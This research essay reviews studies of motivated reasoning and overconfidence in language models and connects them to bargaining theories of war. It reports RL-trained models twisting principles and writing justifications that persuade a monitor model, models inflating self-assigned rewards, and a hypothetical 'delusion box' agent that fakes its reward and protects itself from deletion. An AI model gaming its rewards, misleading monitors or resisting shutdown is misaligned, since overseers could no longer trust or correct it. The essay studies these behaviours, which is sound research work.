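A functional test of motivated reasoning holds the evidence fixed and changes only the system's stake in the answer or the conclusion the prompt favours. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) uses a similar design with people, in which each possible state of the world has a payoff and competing explanations fit the same information.

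Suppose an AI adviser initially gives its side a 50% chance of winning a war, then reads two reports. One is three times as likely to appear if its side will win, and the other is three times as likely to appear if it will lose. The reports cancel out, so the estimate should stay at 50%. An adviser that gains from war might accept the good report and dismiss the bad one as unreliable, which would raise its estimate to odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. To test whether the adviser's stake caused the error, an experimenter can give the same reports to an identical adviser with no stake in the war. If that adviser also answers 75%, the error has some other cause.

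The stake must not itself be evidence. For example, a bonus for predicting victory might suggest that the employer knows something about the outcome. The experimenter also has to measure beliefs separately from decisions, because a stake can legitimately change a decision.

Some errors look like wishful thinking but don't depend on who benefits. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked 16 models for the chance that a venture would succeed and, separately, the chance that it would fail. For 14 of the models, the two answers added up to more than 100% on average, and the paper calls the excess "optimism". That label is doubtful, because a model that overrates whatever the question mentions would get the same score, and a model that always answered 90% for success and 10% for failure would score zero. In two models, the study also varied whether the person in the scenario was a stranger,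 the user or the user's friend. This changed the result by less than 2 points, so a tendency to please the user probably doesn't explain it.

### How rewarding a conclusion can train a justification

Even if developers reward only a reasoning model's final answer, reinforcement learning makes everything the model wrote in a successful attempt more likely, including the reasoning, whether or not it was sound.

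Suppose developers reward a model for recommending the bolder of two plans. At first, 90% of its attempts use balanced reasoning, which leads to the bold plan 20% of the time. The other 10% use one-sided reasoning, which leads to the bold plan 90% of the time. Of all attempts, 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% are balanced and rewarded, and 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% are one-sided and rewarded, so a third of the rewarded attempts are one-sided. If the model learns to imitate its rewarded attempts, and each style of reasoning keeps leading to the same answers as before, every round of training multiplies the odds of one-sided reasoning by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. Its share rises from 10% to 33%, then 69%, then 91%, although the developers did not intend to reward it. If they had rewarded correct answers instead, the same process would have favoured whatever reasoning led to correct answers.

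In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) observed something like motivated reasoning in Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model. They trained it in five ways. In one, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In the other four, they gave it everyday decisions and rewarded one kind of choice each time: the safer option, the riskier option, an immediate payoff, or a larger delayed one. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and they trained it with the best-scoring response as a good example and the worst as a bad one. Scores usually reached the maximum within ten rounds.

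The trained models then answered new questions, with a list of principles in the prompt that called for the opposite behaviour. The more training a model had received, the less often it followed the principles, and the more it twisted them to fit what it had learned to do. One response turned down a larger delayed payoff on the grounds that the model might not need it in a year. Another argued that a racist essay would do good by making people angry and so leading to social change.

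To measure the trend, Howe and Carroll had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). The ratings rose over training in all five settings. One of the researchers independently rated 50 responses, and matched Gemini's score on 27 and was within one point on 46. The justifications could also persuade a small monitoring model to approve answers it would otherwise have rejected.

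The best evidence is that models trained in opposite directions on the same set of decisions each learned to argue for what their own training had rewarded. But the main prompt encouraged this, because the model had to give its preferred answer before working through the principles. When the models were just instructed to follow the principles, they complied more often, and motivated reasoning rose less smoothly. Each experiment was also run only once. The evidence is further limited because the models were misreading instructions, and many of the decisions had no correct answer. An AI that disobeys by twisting its instructions may still accurately estimate its chances of winning a war.

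### Reading the model's activations

A model might settle on an answer before it writes any reasoning. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for signs of this in the internal activity of three small open models (Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B). They asked each multiple-choice question once without a hint, then again with a hint towards each possible answer in turn. The hint was an expert's opinion, a tag in the prompt marking an answer as correct, or an earlier reply that the experimenters inserted to make it look as if the model had already given that answer.

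A response counted as motivated if the model switched to the hinted answer, aligned if it would have chosen that answer anyway, and resistant if it kept its original answer. The researchers set aside responses whose reasoning mentioned the hint, then trained probes (small statistical models that read a network's activations) to tell the remaining cases apart.

The probes could partly predict which responses would be motivated before the models had written a word. Given one motivated response and one other, both chosen at random, a probe scored the motivated one higher 65 to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the narrower task of separating motivated from aligned responses, these early probes did about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model that read the full written reasoning. Probes that read the activations at the end of the reasoning did clearly better than GPT-5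 nano for Qwen and Gemma, but only slightly better for Llama.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also tried to recover the hint from the activations. In one set of Qwen's responses to an expert's hint, a probe identified the hinted answer 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning and 95% near the end, but in the middle it did little better than the 25% expected by chance. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. However, hints were also easy to recover when the model had resisted them, so being able to recover a hint doesn't show that it affected the answer.

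The probes may predict the switch early by detecting uncertainty rather than a decision already made, since a model's answer is easier to change when the model is uncertain. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features the probes use and whether those features cause the switch.

Following an expert's hint can also be rational. Suppose a model gives answer A a 40% chance, B 30%, and C and D 15% each. An expert who is right 70% of the time, and otherwise equally likely to pick any wrong answer, says B. Probability theory then gives B a chance of

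0.3 × 0.7 / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 75%

The model should switch. It would be wrong, though, to present the answer as its own analysis, because that hides from the reader that the answer depends entirely on the expert.

### Same data, different labels

An agent that analyses data itself has more room to favour a conclusion, because it chooses the method. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four recent agents 20,000 artificial health records and asked whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The numbers were always the same, but Yang labelled the exposure as alcohol in some cases and COVID-19 vaccination in others. In separate questions, all the agents had rated alcohol a much more likely cause than vaccination.

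The exposure was harmful in these data. An agent could find this by adjusting for differences that existed before the exposure. If it also adjusted for doctor's visits and medication after the exposure, the estimated harm shrank or disappeared. In a second version, Yang made the exposure harmless, and the same mistaken adjustment made it look harmful. The table gives the share of runs in which each agent based its answer on the mistaken analysis.

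| Agent | Harmful exposure, called alcohol | Harmful exposure, called a vaccine | Harmless exposure, called alcohol | Harmless exposure, called a vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Three of the agents made the mistake more often when it made the vaccine look harmless, and two of them also made it more often when it made alcohol look harmful. After finding the correct analysis, Claude ran an average of 4.5 more commands for the harmful "vaccine" and 1.1 for "alcohol". Yang calls this suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning. An agent with a fixed view of which adjustments were right would have made the same choice in both versions.

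But an unbiased analyst could also reverse her choice if she was unsure about the method. Suppose she thinks exactly one of the two analyses is right, with even odds, and that a vaccine has a 2% chance of causing throat cancer. If one analysis shows harm and the other doesn't, the odds that the one showing harm is right are 0.02 to 0.98, or 1 to 49, so she should prefer whichever analysis shows no harm. If, before seeing the results, she was 99% sure of the method that shows harm, the odds become 0.99 × 0.02 to 0.01 × 0.98, or about 2 to 1 in its favour. So the agents' choices show bias only if the agents should have been confident about the method. They probably should have been, since the data files described the visits and medication as measured during follow-up.

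Clearer instructions helped only partly. Yang first told GLM-5.2 which effect to estimate, then also stated that the visits and medication came after the exposure. The share of runs in which it found the "vaccine" harmful rose from 12% to 28% and then to 46%, while for "alcohol" it stayed at 100%. With both clarifications, its numerical estimates for the two labels were much closer together, so it seems to have required stronger evidence to call the vaccine harmful.

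That is closer to confirmation bias than to motivated reasoning, because the agents gained nothing from either answer. Such a bias could still cause a war. Yang also gave the agents identical evidence about an invasion and asked for the attacker's chance of decisive success, which was 58% in every dataset. Their estimates tended to be higher when the invasion was labeled as Turkey attacking Cyprus than as China attacking Taiwan. GPT-5.6 Sol was again mostly an exception, and its reasoning suggests this was because it often chose a rule for the analysis and kept to it whatever the results.

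How much room a task leaves for judgment seems to matter in all these experiments. Clearer instructions narrowed GLM's gap, and the hints in Mirtaheri and Belkin's tests swayed models more on common-sense questions than on algebra. According to Kunda, people likewise believe what they want only as far as they can justify it. A forecast of a war leaves a lot of room for justification.

### Human experiments and assigned personas

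If models absorbed motivated reasoning from human text, the cues that trigger it in people might also trigger it in models. Pate, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* by giving ten models the materials from four studies of American political opinion, which had 8,558 human participants. In the first study, on an energy law, people followed their party more closely when told they would have to justify their party affiliation. In the second, politicised information lowered people's support for fracking and carbon nanotubes, and warnings or corrections restored it. In the third, on oil drilling and an immigration bill, people moved towards their party's position only when they read that the parties were polarised. In the fourth, party endorsements, polarisation and personal importance affected people's opinions on tax cuts and a student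 bill.

Pate and colleagues ranked the conditions of each study by how much support they produced and compared the models' ranking with people's. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, 0 means there is no relation, and −1 means the order is reversed. Only three models answered often enough to be compared on all four studies.

| Study | GPT-4o mini | o3-mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
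| Energy law | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Fracking and nanotubes | 0.50 | −0.02 | 0.31 |
| Oil drilling and immigration | −0.26 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Tax cuts and student bill | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Only two of these twelve correlations are statistically significant, those for GPT-4o mini on the energy law and Qwen on oil drilling and immigration. The models' ratings of argument strength in the third study were closer to people's, with significant correlations of 0.38 to 0.52 for six of the seven models that gave enough answers. But that study also varied how strong the arguments were, so the models may simply have recognised which were stronger. Their ratings in the fourth study were barely related to people's.

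Pate and colleagues conclude that the models don't reproduce human motivated reasoning. This conclusion is correct but limited, because a reminder to justify one's party affiliation can't give a motive to a model that has no party. The result is better evidence about these particular cues than about whether models can reason in a motivated way at all.

Other researchers have assigned models an identity or role that might motivate biased reasoning. Dash and colleagues (2025), in *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, gave models traits such as a political affiliation or a gender. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) examines models that summarise court cases from an assigned legal role. Pate and colleagues report that such personas biased models in ways that resemble motivated reasoning. But when they added demographic personas to the fracking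 and nanotube study, their models still failed to match people.

Persona experiments are hard to interpret because a model told to play a partisan should argue like one. The model may also be trying to please the user. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) addresses this by separately varying the model's persona, the user's identity and the user's opinion in tests of 13 models.

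Personas matter in practice because a company or government that uses an AI negotiator will tell it whose side it is on. If that role affects only the arguments the system makes, the other side faces an ordinary advocate. If it also raises the system's own estimate of what it could win by refusing to settle, the system may refuse a good offer. An experimenter could assign two copies of a system to opposite sides of a dispute, give them the same case file, and reward each for an accurate private forecast of the outcome. If each copy still predicted a better result for its own side than the other copy did, role-playing would not be a good explanation for the difference.

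### Imitation or unfaithful explanation

Imitation probably explains the form of the models' excuses, since human text is full of one-sided arguments and a model that had never read any might not know how to write them. But it doesn't explain which side the models took in Howe and Carroll's experiment, where models with the same pretraining argued for opposite options after receiving different rewards. We would also expect a pure imitator to match people much better than the models did in the political studies.

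A more serious objection is that the written reasoning may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Howe and Carroll distinguish this from motivated reasoning. A model could accurately write down a slanted line of thought, or it could reach an answer in some other way and write a plausible argument afterwards. Their experiment doesn't show which of these happened. An experimenter could test this by replacing the slanted passages with balanced ones. If the answer never changed, the slanted passages probably had little effect on it.

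Yang's results are less open to this objection because the labels changed which analyses the agents ran and which estimates they reported. But the results are weaker evidence of a motive, since prior beliefs could explain them. So the experiments provide fairly good evidence that rewards and prior beliefs can slant a model's reasoning, but not that a model comes to hold a false belief about its own prospects because the belief would benefit it.

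### The delusion box

In the extreme case, an agent can change the evidence it receives instead of misjudging it. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a hypothetical "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's senses. The agent programs the box with a function d, so that when the world produces the observation o, the agent receives d(o).

They argue that an agent trained to maximise reward will program the box to show it the highest possible reward, 1, at every step. Let P be the agent's confidence that it has such a box, and r its average reward without using it. Trying the box is worth at least P. Not trying it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), which assumes that the agent would earn the full reward in any world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time

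P > 1 / (2 − r)

If it normally earns 0.5, it needs to be 67% sure. An agent that pursues a goal would use the box to show itself observations that look like success, and one rewarded for correct predictions would show itself something predictable. Only a knowledge-seeking agent would avoid relying on the box, because it can't learn anything about the outside world from it.

In ordinary motivated reasoning, a person receives accurate evidence but misjudges it without noticing. An agent with a delusion box, which lets it alter its own inputs, can reason perfectly. Ring and Orseau point out that the reward-maximising agent can still think and receive information, because it needs to fake only the reward. It could know that a war was going badly and be indifferent. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents are closer to self-deceived people, because they have to shut out real information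 about the world.

A deluded agent may still be harmful. If the outside world can alter or delete its code, a reward-maximising agent has to protect itself to keep receiving the false reward. Ring and Orseau argue that in a simplified case it would behave exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. They suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first seek safety by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

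*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard's response, notes that these arguments are not complete proofs. Hibbard proposes basing an agent's values on its model of the world instead of its raw observations. Such an agent would gain nothing from a fake victory, because its model would still show a defeat. This works only if the model is accurate, as *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges, and motivated reasoning would distort the model.

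Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested a simple setup related to the delusion box. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do a task and then grade their own work from 0 to 1. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the models also graded themselves, but the reward depended on the real quality of the work. This is a clean version of the functional test because these conditions differ only in whether a high grade earns reward.

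The models' grades for their own summaries of news articles exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 when the grades determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't. The 0.55 gap may be partly an artefact, because the quality measure counts words shared with a reference summary, and a good summary can score low on it. The inflation was much smaller, about 0.20, when the models judged whether a film review was positive, a question with a clear answer. But the experiment measured only the grades the models wrote, and they could have learned to write high numbers without coming to believe that their summaries were good.

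## How overrating one's chances can prevent a settlement

The least an agent will accept to settle a dispute depends on how likely it thinks it is to win a fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, an influential political science paper, Fearon (1995) asks why wars happen even though both sides know beforehand that they are costly. Whatever division of land or money a war ends in, both sides would have done better to agree on that division at the start and keep what the fighting destroyed. Even if each side expects to gain more from war than it loses, that doesn't explain why they fight, because each could gain still more from a deal that shares the savings.

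### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth V. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize, and fighting costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B, whoever wins. A believes that it would win with probability p_A, and B believes that it would win with probability p_B. A settlement gives x to A and the rest to B. If both care only about the average amount they receive, A will accept when

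x ≥ p_A × V − c_A

and B will accept when V − x ≥ p_B × V − c_B, which is the same as

x ≤ V − p_B × V + c_B

The values of x that satisfy both conditions form the bargaining range. It is empty when the least A will take is more than the most B will give, which happens when

p_A + p_B − 1 > (c_A + c_B) / V

The left side measures mutual optimism, the amount by which the two parties' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100%. It is zero if they agree about the odds. Since fighting involves losses, they can then always find a settlement that both prefer to fighting, even if one of them is nearly certain to win.

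Suppose the prize is $100 and fighting costs each side $10. If both sides put their chances of winning at 50%, each expects $50 − $10 = $40 from a fight, so any settlement that gives A between $40 and $60 suits both. If both put their chances at 70%, each expects $60 and won't accept less. Together they want at least $120, but there is only $100 to divide. The left side of the formula is then 0.4 and the right side is 0.2, so they fight. If the real odds are even, each gets $40 on average from the fight, whereas an even split would have given each $50.

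Optimism narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept before it eliminates that range. If each side puts its chance of winning at 60%, each wants at least $50, so an even split is the only settlement left, and they still have to find it.

Overconfidence on one side does not always cause a fight. Suppose A believes it has a 90% chance of winning and B, which is timid, gives itself 20%. A wants at least $80 and B wants at least $10, so they can settle, and A gets far more than the $40 that a fight at even odds is really worth to it. A side can therefore gain by sincerely believing its own exaggerations, but this depends on its rival. If B correctly believes that the odds are even, they can settle if A puts its own chance at 70% or lower, but they go to war if A puts it any higher.

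The more a fight would cost each side, the more they can overrate their chances and still settle. If two sides dispute $100 and fighting would cost each of them $50, they could agree to an even split even if both were certain of winning. If fighting would cost each only $1, they would fight whenever their estimates of their own chances added up to more than 102%. This is a reason to worry about AI systems that can attack cheaply, for instance with software instead of soldiers. Their fights would do less damage, but much less overconfidence would be enough to start one.

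Fearon's result depends on three assumptions. One side has some true probability of winning, although neither side may know it. Neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and if they dislike risk, the range of settlements both prefer to war is wider. The sides must also be able to divide the prize. This looks doubtful for something like a throne, but they could draw lots or compensate the loser with money. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible prizes don't really provide a separate explanation of war, and that the problem is that the sides can't commit to an agreement.

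### Why the two sides don't compare notes

In early 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. The two estimates added up to nearly 150%, so on the simple formula the countries could have settled only if their combined losses from war would be worth at least about half of what they were fighting over. According to Fearon, Russia made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria because its leaders didn't believe Japan would dare to attack. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew more about how much its own army had improved.

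Two governments can disagree like this for several reasons. Emotion may lead their leaders to believe, for example, that their own soldiers are braver than the enemy's. The question may be so complex that capable analysts reach different answers. Or each side may know things that the other doesn't. Fearon accepts only the last as a rational disagreement, following the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that rational agents with the same information should hold the same beliefs. Fearon finds the other two plausible but treats them as failures of reasoning.

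Private information doesn't fully explain a war either, because the two sides could share it and avoid fighting. Fearon argues that they have reasons to lie or keep quiet. A weak state gains by claiming to be strong, so its rival discounts such claims even when they are true. When Russia warned Germany in July 1914 that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A state could be more convincing if it revealed its war plans, but doing so may make them useless.

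His other main explanation is a commitment problem, in which both sides would like to settle but at least one would later have a reason to break the agreement. A rising power, for example, may be unable to promise credibly that it won't demand more once it is stronger.

Overconfidence can also prevent a settlement, even when one side has proved its strength to the other. Suppose Japan had given Russia honest proof of its strength. A rational Russian government would have lowered its estimate of its chances of winning, but an overconfident one might have decided that the figures were wrong, or that they didn't matter because Russian soldiers fought better.

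### Debates in which both models expect to win

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) looked for mutual optimism in language models. The study held 60 three-round debates among ten models, on six policy motions adapted from the World Schools Debating Championships. The models wrote their opening speeches without seeing each other's, but in later rounds they could read all the earlier speeches. After every speech, each model privately bet an amount from 0 to 100 to show how likely it thought it was to win.

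If debaters judge their chances accurately, the two sides' bets should average 50%. A model may be right to be confident if it is better than its opponent or has the easier side, but its opponent should then be equally doubtful. The average opening bet was 72.9%, and it rose to 83.3% by the last round, after the models had read the arguments against them. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides' final bets were 75% or more.

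Prasad and Nguyen then ran three more sets of debates between copies of the same model, telling the models each time that their opponent was equally capable. In one set they also told the models that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, and in another they showed both models both sides' bets.

| Debate | Opening bet | Closing bet | Both sides above 75% at the end | Combined cost of fighting needed for a settlement over $100 |
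|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% | $67 |
| Copies | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% | $50 |
| Copies told the chance was 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% | $14 |
| Copies shown each other's bets | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% | $48 |

The last column applies the bargaining formula to two sides that both hold the average closing belief. The opening figure for different models, 72.9%, is already high enough to make two sides fight when fighting would cost each of them $10. If both put their chances at 72.9%, then p_A + p_B − 1 = 0.458, and they can settle over a $100 prize only if fighting would cost them at least about $46 in total. Only copies that knew the odds could have settled at $10 each.

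When the experimenters told a model that it faced a highly skilled debater, which was really another copy of the model, its opening bet averaged 63.9%, surprisingly close to its bet against an equal. Its confidence then rose by 6.7 points instead of 11.1. Instructing the model to think about why its opponent might win limited the rise further, to about 3 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%.

In an earlier study that Prasad and Nguyen cite, American college debaters also overrated their chances, putting them at 65% on average. But their estimates varied much more than the models' opening bets, with a standard deviation of 35 points compared with about 8. This difference could affect how often bargaining ends in a settlement. When confidence varies a lot, a confident agent will often meet a doubtful one and settle. If all the agents are fairly overconfident, they will rarely meet one that gives way.

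The bets are an imperfect measure of overconfidence. The prompts asked the models to think of their bets as dollars, and a gambler who is 60% sure of winning at even odds might sensibly bet everything. But the models probably treated the bets as probabilities, since those told they had an even chance of winning bet 50 on average. The experimenters also could not establish who had really won. Their AI judges disagreed with one another and sometimes with themselves, and the side opposing the motion won about 70% of the time. The average bets were still too high, because only one side can win, whoever the judge is.

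A debate is also very different from a fight. The models couldn't settle, losing carried no penalty, and they won by impressing a judge. They were playing advocates and may have bet high as part of the role. A closer test would offer both models a split of the prize before the last speech and lower both scores if either refused. A model that put its chance of winning at 80% but still accepted an even split would pose little danger.

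All ten models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not describe current systems. Prasad and Nguyen found no relation between overconfidence and a model's size or benchmark scores, but ten models are too few to rule one out.

### What an opponent's willingness to fight reveals

An opponent's confidence is evidence about who will win. The economist Robert Aumann showed in 1976 that rational agents with a common prior can't "agree to disagree". Agents have a common prior if they would hold the same beliefs given the same information. Aumann proved that such agents must hold the same beliefs if those beliefs are common knowledge, meaning that each agent knows what the other believes, knows that the other knows this, and so on. An agent that gives itself a 70% chance of winning and then learns that its rival also gives itself 70% should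 therefore consider what evidence the rival has seen.

Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, use this idea to argue that mutual optimism can't cause a war between rational states. In their example, Alice and Bob each roll a die and look only at their own. They then say at the same moment whether they want to play. If both do, whoever rolled the higher number wins 1 point from the other, and each also loses less than 1/6 of a point for playing. If either declines, nothing happens.

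Suppose Alice rolls a 4. It beats three of Bob's possible numbers and loses to two, so she expects to gain 3/6 − 2/6 = 1/6, which is more than the cost. It seems that she and Bob should each play with a 4 or higher. But if Bob plays only with a 4 or higher, Alice's 4 can at best tie, so she shouldn't play with it. Bob can work this out too, so both drop their 4s. A 5 can then at best tie, so they drop their 5s as well. A 6 is then certain to tie and still costs something to play, so neither of them ever plays.

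The general proof takes only a few lines. Consider all the situations in which war breaks out, and average over them. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two sides' chances of winning, r₁ and r₂ the shares they would get by negotiating, and c₁ and c₂ their costs of fighting. If both choose war, then p₁ ≥ r₁ + c₁ and p₂ ≥ r₂ + c₂. Adding these gives

p₁ + p₂ ≥ r₁ + r₂ + c₁ + c₂

With a common prior, the chances add up to 1, and so do the shares. The inequality therefore requires 1 ≥ 1 + c₁ + c₂, which is impossible if fighting costs anything.

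The debates in which copies saw each other's bets come close to testing whether language models reason like this. A model that bet 65 and saw an equally capable opponent bet the same should have moved towards 50. Instead, average confidence rose by 10.7 points, about as much as when the bets were private. A public bet might be a bluff, and when a model gave a figure in its private reasoning, its public bet differed from that figure about a fifth of the time. The chance of a bluff could justify giving the opponent's bet less weight, but not becoming more confident.

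Fey and Ramsay extend their result to some agents that reason badly, including those that ignore bad news. This is surprising, because ignoring bad news seems like an obvious way to become too optimistic. But the extension can't cover every error. If two agents each start out believing they have a 70% chance of winning, without any private information to support that belief, they have nothing to learn from each other's willingness to fight. Fey and Ramsay themselves identify conditions that, if broken, would allow wars caused by mutual optimism.

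A biased agent may also misinterpret evidence. Slantchev and Tarar's *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* describes a leader who thinks he is plainly stronger and that his opponent can't see it. Her willingness to fight doesn't change his mind, because he takes it as another sign of her poor judgment. She may think the same of him.

### Offers that risk a war

Slantchev and Tarar also think that mutual optimism can lead rational states to war. They object to the 2007 argument's assumption that either side can always prevent a war by choosing negotiation, even if the other would rather fight than accept the result. In their model, one side makes an offer and the other accepts it or attacks.

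Suppose A holds the whole $100 and B demands a share. Fighting again costs $10 each. B knows whether it is strong, with a 70% chance of winning, or weak, with a 30% chance. A strong B will accept $60 or more, and a weak B will accept $20 or more. A can buy certain peace by offering $60, which leaves it with $40. Or it can offer $20 and keep $80 if B is weak. If B is strong, it will attack, and A will get 0.3 × $100 − $10 = $20 on average. If A thinks that B is strong with probability q, the low offer is worth

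(1 − q) × 80 + q × 20 = 80 − 60q

This is more than $40 whenever q is less than two-thirds. At q = 60%, for example, the low offer is worth $44, so A makes it, and if B is strong there is a war.

With q at 60%, A gives itself a 46% chance of winning, and the strong B gives itself 70%. These estimates add up to 116%, which exceeds 100% by less than the 20 points that would rule out a settlement both prefer to war. Both would therefore have preferred a settlement giving B between $60 and $64 to this war. They fight because A risks war for a chance at a better deal. The bargaining formula shows when no settlement is possible, but agents can still fight when a settlement is possible.

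Slantchev and Tarar call A optimistic whenever q is low enough to make the gamble worthwhile, and B optimistic when B is strong. By that definition, war occurs in their model exactly when both sides are optimistic. The definition is broad, since A counts as optimistic here even though it believes its opponent is probably strong.

The model also shows how a bias can turn peace into war. Suppose A's evidence supports a 75% chance that B is strong. An accurate A would offer $60, and nobody would fight. If A overrates itself and puts the chance at 50%, it will offer $20 and expect to keep $50 on average. At the 75% chance its evidence supports, A would keep only $35 on average, and the offer would lead to war 75% of the time.

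Fey and Ramsay object to models of this kind. They argue that when B refuses the low offer, A learns that B is strong and would now gladly offer $60. A would make that offer if the two had a hotline, so the war occurs only because the rules of the game don't let A call. Slantchev and Tarar answer that if a hotline could always prevent an attack, A would have no reason to offer anything. A could keep making worthless proposals forever, and B would get nothing. They also show that when B might have any of three levels of strength, A can remain optimistic after the first refusal and make another offer that is too low.

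Their reply seems right about war, since an attacker doesn't usually need its victim's permission. In a second paper, *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) consider models where either side can start a war, and argue that mutual optimism is then neither necessary nor sufficient for war. That is a good objection to treating optimism as the explanation of all wars. But optimism can still make war more likely, so an overconfident agent could still be dangerous.

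### Agents that share everything and still disagree

All of the rational arguments above assume a common prior. Clifton leaves more room for disagreement by defining a rational agent only as one that maximizes its expected utility, given what it believes. He builds on Fearon's explanations to list the ways in which such agents could end up in a costly conflict, meaning one whose outcome all of them like less than some alternative:

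- They have private information about their strength or willingness to fight, and they can't or won't disclose it.
- They can't make binding promises to keep the peace.
- They fail to coordinate, for example because each commits itself to a demand before it knows what the other has committed to.

An appendix adds rarer cases, such as a prize the agents can neither divide nor award by lottery and a fear that the other side punishes cooperation. Clifton believes the list is complete apart from a few implausible exceptions.

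Two agents that have shared all their information and still each believe they have a 70% chance of victory don't obviously fit anywhere on the list. They could commit to a division of the prize, but neither wants such a deal because each expects $60 from fighting. They also haven't failed to coordinate, since each correctly predicts that the other will fight. Yet the conflict is costly by Clifton's definition. If A wins, it ends up with $90 and B loses $10, and both would have preferred a settlement of $95 for A and $5 for B.

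One alternative that both sides might prefer before the war is a simulated war that both trust to pick the winner as a real war would. Each would expect to win it 70% of the time, and it would cost almost nothing, so each would value it at about $70 and choose it over fighting. If they fought anyway, it would be because they couldn't rely on the loser to hand over the prize. That is a commitment problem, which is on Clifton's list. But agents that disagree about who would win a war may well disagree about how to simulate one. In that case, different priors seem to be a separate cause of conflict that the list leaves out.

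In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges calls this the prior selection problem. Many different priors are reasonable, and rationality does not require any particular one. Separately trained AI systems could end up with different priors because their training started from different random numbers or used different opponents. More intelligent systems might still disagree, since the evidence about how another agent will behave often fits several theories.

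The two systems can't easily solve this by agreeing on one prior. If they adopt A's belief that A would win 70% of the time, A gets between $60 and $80 in the settlement. If they adopt B's belief, A gets between $20 and $40. As Torges recognises, in arguing about whose prior to use, they would also be arguing about how to divide the money. Training the systems in the same way may not be enough either. Copies of one model are presumably the systems most likely to start from the same prior, yet they still bet 64% each when they had to argue opposite sides.

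Evidence can bring different priors together, but some of that evidence may come from fighting. *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (Alastair Smith and Allan Stam, 2004) presents a theory in which nations start with different beliefs about who would win, and the results of battles bring those beliefs closer until the nations can settle.

To estimate how long this might take, suppose the two sides fight small skirmishes before a decisive battle, and A has the same chance of winning each skirmish as of winning the battle. Each side begins as confident as if it had already won 7 skirmishes out of 10. After n real skirmishes, of which A has won w, A puts its chance at (7 + w)/(10 + n), while B puts A's chance at (3 + w)/(10 + n). These estimates differ by 4/(10 + n), no matter who has won the skirmishes. The difference starts at 0.4 and falls to 0.2, where a settlement becomes possible, after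 10 skirmishes. If each side had begun as confident as if it had won 70 out of 100, it would take 100 skirmishes. Both sides in this example update correctly, but an agent that explained away its defeats might never settle.

But optimism doesn't always delay agreement. In *Bargaining without a Common Prior*, the economist Muhamet Yildiz (2003) studied two sides dividing a prize that loses value while they wait. In his model, a side gets its bargaining power from making offers, and each side is too optimistic about how often it will get to make them. Yildiz proved that if both will stay optimistic for long enough, they agree immediately. An optimist has a reason to wait if it expects its opponent to become less optimistic soon and accept a smaller share. If the opponent will be just as optimistic tomorrow, it will insist on just as large a share, so waiting gains very little.

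This result is reassuring about negotiations that might otherwise drag on, but less so about war, because the sides in Yildiz's model can only bargain. In the $100 example, each side can attack without the other's consent and expects $60 if it does. Knowing that the opponent will never change its mind does not make attacking less attractive.

### Overconfident people

Bargaining theory assumes that agents act on their estimates. *Overconfidence in wargames* (Johnson, McDermott and colleagues, 2006) provides some experimental evidence that people do. Participants played national leaders in a simulated crisis. They overrated their chances, and the more overconfident players were more likely to attack. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more. Players with more testosterone also had higher expectations, but this didn't hold among the men or among the women separately, so testosterone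 may not have affected expectations.

In the experiment, overconfidence was correlated with attacking but may not have caused it. People who like fighting might both expect to win and attack more. A better test would give randomly chosen players misleadingly good news about their strength and see whether they attacked more. Schwardmann and van der Weele used feedback in a similar way in their study of persuasion. The players also risked far less than a leader does in a real war, and the greater potential losses might make a leader more careful.

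Human overconfidence matters for conflicts with machines too, because a settlement depends on what both sides believe. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to a general AI that has about as much power as people and goals that conflict with theirs. He expects the odds in such a war to be very hard to judge, because test scores don't translate into chances of victory, there would be no earlier wars between people and AI to learn from, and the fighting might take place largely through computer networks.

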